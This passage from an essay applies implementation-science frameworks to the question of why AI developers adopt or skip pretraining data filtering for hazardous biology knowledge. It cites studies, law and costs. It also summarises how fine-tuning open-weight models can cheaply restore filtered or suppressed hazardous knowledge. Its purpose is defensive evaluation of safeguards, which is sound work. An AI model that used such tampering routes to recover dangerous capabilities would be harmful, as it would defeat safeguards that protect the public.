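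Two other experiments support the basic finding. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that filtering cut a model's margin above random guessing by a third on a test of harmful capabilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical text as a harmless substitute and found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, removing individual tokens left a model only as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about a 30th of the computing.

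Researchers disagree about how long the effect of data filtering lasts once a model is public. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences but left out those from viruses. The models did worse on tasks about viral proteins, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost at most about $80. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

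Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, but O'Brien and colleagues say their own attack dataset came from a project that cost over $200,000. It also assumes that 10,000 steps would fully restore the lost knowledge, while they describe their models as resisting an attack of that length. Both teams agree that filtering survives tampering much better than later safeguards do. Filtering would stop someone who does not know how to fine-tune a model, though a skilled team with the right data could probably undo it.

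The evidence seems good enough for developers of open-weight models to try filtering on their own models, but it does not show that filtering alone would make a dangerous model safe to release. The case for filtering is weaker for companies that keep their weights private, because they can also monitor users and block answers. The language models whose sizes these papers report have at most 6.9 billion parameters, so a frontier company may reasonably want a test on a larger model first.

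### Defining adoption, reach and fidelity

An investigator has to establish that a developer does not filter its pretraining data before asking why. Some developers do filter. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, which documents its open-weight models, reports that the company filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two biological models, excluded many viral sequences from the training data.

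Rathi and Radford write that most frontier companies use basic filtering for safety. But O'Brien and colleagues examined several developers' statements and found none that specified what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, for instance, mentions safety classifiers that help keep out "harmful or sensitive content". Counting such statements would suggest widespread adoption but reveal little about its quality.

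| Outcome | Meaning for this method | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The developer decides to filter a model's data for a named hazard | A dated decision, or the filter's code |
| Reach | The share of its models, and of their training text, that the filter covers | A list of models and datasets |
| Fidelity | The filter catches the hazardous text it is meant to catch | Expert labels on a sample of the text |

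Suppose a filter catches 90% of the hazardous documents in a company's web text, but the company never runs it on the scientific journals that hold 30% of its hazardous documents. The filter then removes only 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% of them. The company could truthfully say that it filters its data, but the model might still learn a good deal from the remaining 37%. To find out whether the filter achieved its purpose, the investigator would have to test the model's knowledge before and after fine-tuning.

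### Filling in the CFIR

The CFIR prompts an investigator to compare filtering with other methods. Two new alternatives confine hazardous knowledge to one part of a model, which the developer can then remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that one method removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia with less damage to other knowledge than filtering caused. The other method, from Roland and colleagues' *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), worked as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and far better when only some of the data had labels. It would also let a company give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, a version of the model that keeps the hazardous knowledge.

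The cost of filtering is more complicated than the 0.83% figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among the difficulties of filtering at scale. Secrecy makes it hard to tell how companies weigh these problems. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies hide the details of pretraining because of competition and copyright risks.

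The table separates what the sources document from conjectures about developers' reasons.

| CFIR construct | Documented | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Filtering works on substitute topics in fairly small models; its durability is in dispute | Frontier companies doubt that the results apply to their models |
| Relative advantage | It resists tampering better than later safeguards; newer methods may match or beat it | Companies with private weights see little extra benefit, and others are waiting for the newer methods |
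| Trialability | The main experiments trained models from scratch | Teams will not risk an expensive training run on a trial |
| Cost | The second filtering step took under 1% of training compute | Expert time and lost data cost more than the computing |
| Compatibility | Filtering whole documents made it harder to teach a model which questions to refuse | Filtering fits easily into existing work on data quality |
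| Relative priority | Practitioners in many companies lack time for responsible AI work | Filtering loses out to work that raises test scores |
| Market pressure | Companies keep pretraining secret, according to Biderman | They fear that customers will prefer a rival's model that knows more biology |
| Policies and laws | Neither of the two main laws specifically requires filtering | Companies choose safeguards that are easier to show to a regulator |

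Damschroder and colleagues define trialability as the ability to test an intervention on a small scale and to undo it. Filtering is hard to test this way and hard to undo. A small model may have learned too little for a test to reveal any effect. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as their test case partly because they could not afford models large enough to study truly dangerous abilities. Undoing the filter requires at least partly retraining the model.

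The documented column casts doubt on computing cost as an explanation. A company that can afford to train a model can almost certainly afford to run the filter. Most other explanations will remain conjectures until someone interviews the people who make the decision.

### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act (2024) has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary EU code of practice lists filtering training data as an example of a safeguard. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Developers can comply with both laws by using safeguards other than data filtering.

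Small models mostly fall outside these rules. Training one of the models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/440 of the EU threshold. This estimate uses the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained took fewer operations, but such specialised models can also help people design dangerous viruses.

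A stricter law would encourage filtering most if it required evaluators to fine-tune open-weight models before testing them, because filtering has its clearest advantage over other safeguards in that setting. Deng and colleagues suggest that expecting regulation can already lead companies to build their capacity for responsible AI work.

An investigator could test whether law makes a difference by comparing a company's filtering before and after a duty took effect. Comparing models just above and below a legal threshold would help separate the law's effect from a general change in the industry.

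### One decision by one person

The CFIR covers the company in more detail than the person who decides. For this reason, *Facilitators and barriers to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services*, a protocol for a study of clinicians, adds COM-B and the TDF to the CFIR.

Suppose the head of training data at an open-weight developer must decide, before the main pretraining run begins, whether to put all the text through a biology filter. Every barrier in this example is a conjecture:

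- *Capability*: The team can adapt published code, but nobody on it knows which virology papers are dangerous.
- *Opportunity*: The company has reserved its chips from Monday, and the biologist who could check the filter is free two weeks later.
- *Motivation*: The head expects blame if the model scores badly in biology, and no credit for an attack that never happens.

Access to a biologist would help with the first barrier, and starting earlier would help with the second. If fear of blame is the main obstacle, the company's leaders would have to agree in advance to accept a slightly lower biology score. The head may also lack the authority to decide, in which case the investigator should study the person who has it instead.

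Several explanations could fit the same public silence. The table gives an observation that would help to tell each from the others.

| Possible explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The company filters but does not say so | Logs show the filter running, or an open-weight model knows ordinary biology but not the hazardous topics |
| It lacks the expertise | It starts filtering when it gets expert help, with the same budget and deadline |
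| Filtering costs too much | It rejects equally expensive filters that would improve the model, and starts when someone pays |
| It fears making the model worse | It starts after a trial on its own data shows no loss |
| It fears its rivals | It agrees to filter if competitors make the same binding promise |
| It has judged the method inadequate | A record from before the decision compares filtering with other safeguards, and new evidence changes its mind |

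Outsiders can check the first explanation for open-weight models without the company's cooperation. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, knowledge that other safeguards had suppressed came back quickly, while models trained on filtered data still lacked it. If hazardous knowledge returns after such fine-tuning, the model had probably learned it and the developer had only suppressed it. If it does not return, the developer may have filtered the training data, or the data may have contained little biology anyway. Testing the model on ordinary biology would help distinguish these cases.

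### The tools in order of usefulness

For an investigator with access to a company, a reasonable order would be:

1. *Implementation outcomes.* Without definitions of adoption, reach and fidelity, the investigator may spend months explaining a refusal that never took place.
2. *COM-B, applied to an exactly specified decision.* It works with a few interviews in a single company, and researchers have already adapted it for programmers. The TDF adds detail but needs more interviews.
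3. *The CFIR, used as a checklist.* It covers rivals and laws, which an interview about one person's decision may miss.
4. *Normalization Process Theory.* It becomes useful after adoption, since a team has to filter again for each new model and may let the work lapse.
5. *Readiness questionnaires and the CFIR-ERIC matching tool.* Readiness scores predict poorly even in health care, and the matching tool relies on the votes of experts in health care implementation.

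This order is a judgement based on one method, and some features of the AI industry make it harder to apply. One is the small number of companies. With the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, a construct would need a correlation of about 0.67 with adoption to reach p < 0.05. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because most of the open-weight developers are also Chinese, so the effects of open weights and country would be hard to separate. Researchers therefore cannot use the CFIR to compare many similar sites, as they did with hospitals. Reardon and colleagues do allow for studies of a single organisation that aim to improve its practice. Researchers could also compare successive models from the same company, though these would not be independent cases.

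Secrecy changes the order for outsiders, for whom the CFIR comes second. They can fill in its entries on law and published evidence from public documents, but they can learn little from COM-B if nobody will talk to them. Former employees might agree to confidential interviews, but people who left over safety may describe the company differently from those who stayed.

The methods also change quickly. Within 14 months of *Deep Ignorance*, other researchers had published a more precise kind of filtering, two possible replacements and a serious challenge to its durability. A three-year study of why companies do not use the 2025 version might therefore find that they had good reason not to. The investigator could instead study how companies keep hazardous knowledge out of their public models, and count any method that does so. The research question would then stay the same as methods change,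 but fidelity would be harder to define.

A more basic difficulty is that the benefits fall mostly on people outside the company. Suppose filtering costs a developer $1 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 1,000. The expected benefit to society is $10 million. If the developer would bear only 2% of the damage, its own expected benefit is $200,000, so it would expect to lose money by filtering. Staff might understand the method and still have no business reason to use it. This problem fits under incentives in the CFIR and under motivation in COM-B. Training and feedback would not change the calculation, but liability or a legal duty could.

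Leaders may also have considered filtering and decided against it. All these tools make it easy to treat such a decision as a barrier to overcome, so an investigator should ask for the company's reasons before looking for a remedy. The refusal may be sound if the company keeps its weights private and has tested its other safeguards well. But if it releases the weights of a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and its only reason is that rivals do the same, then the cause is the rivals' behavior, which implementation strategies aimed at the company's own staff are unlikely to change.
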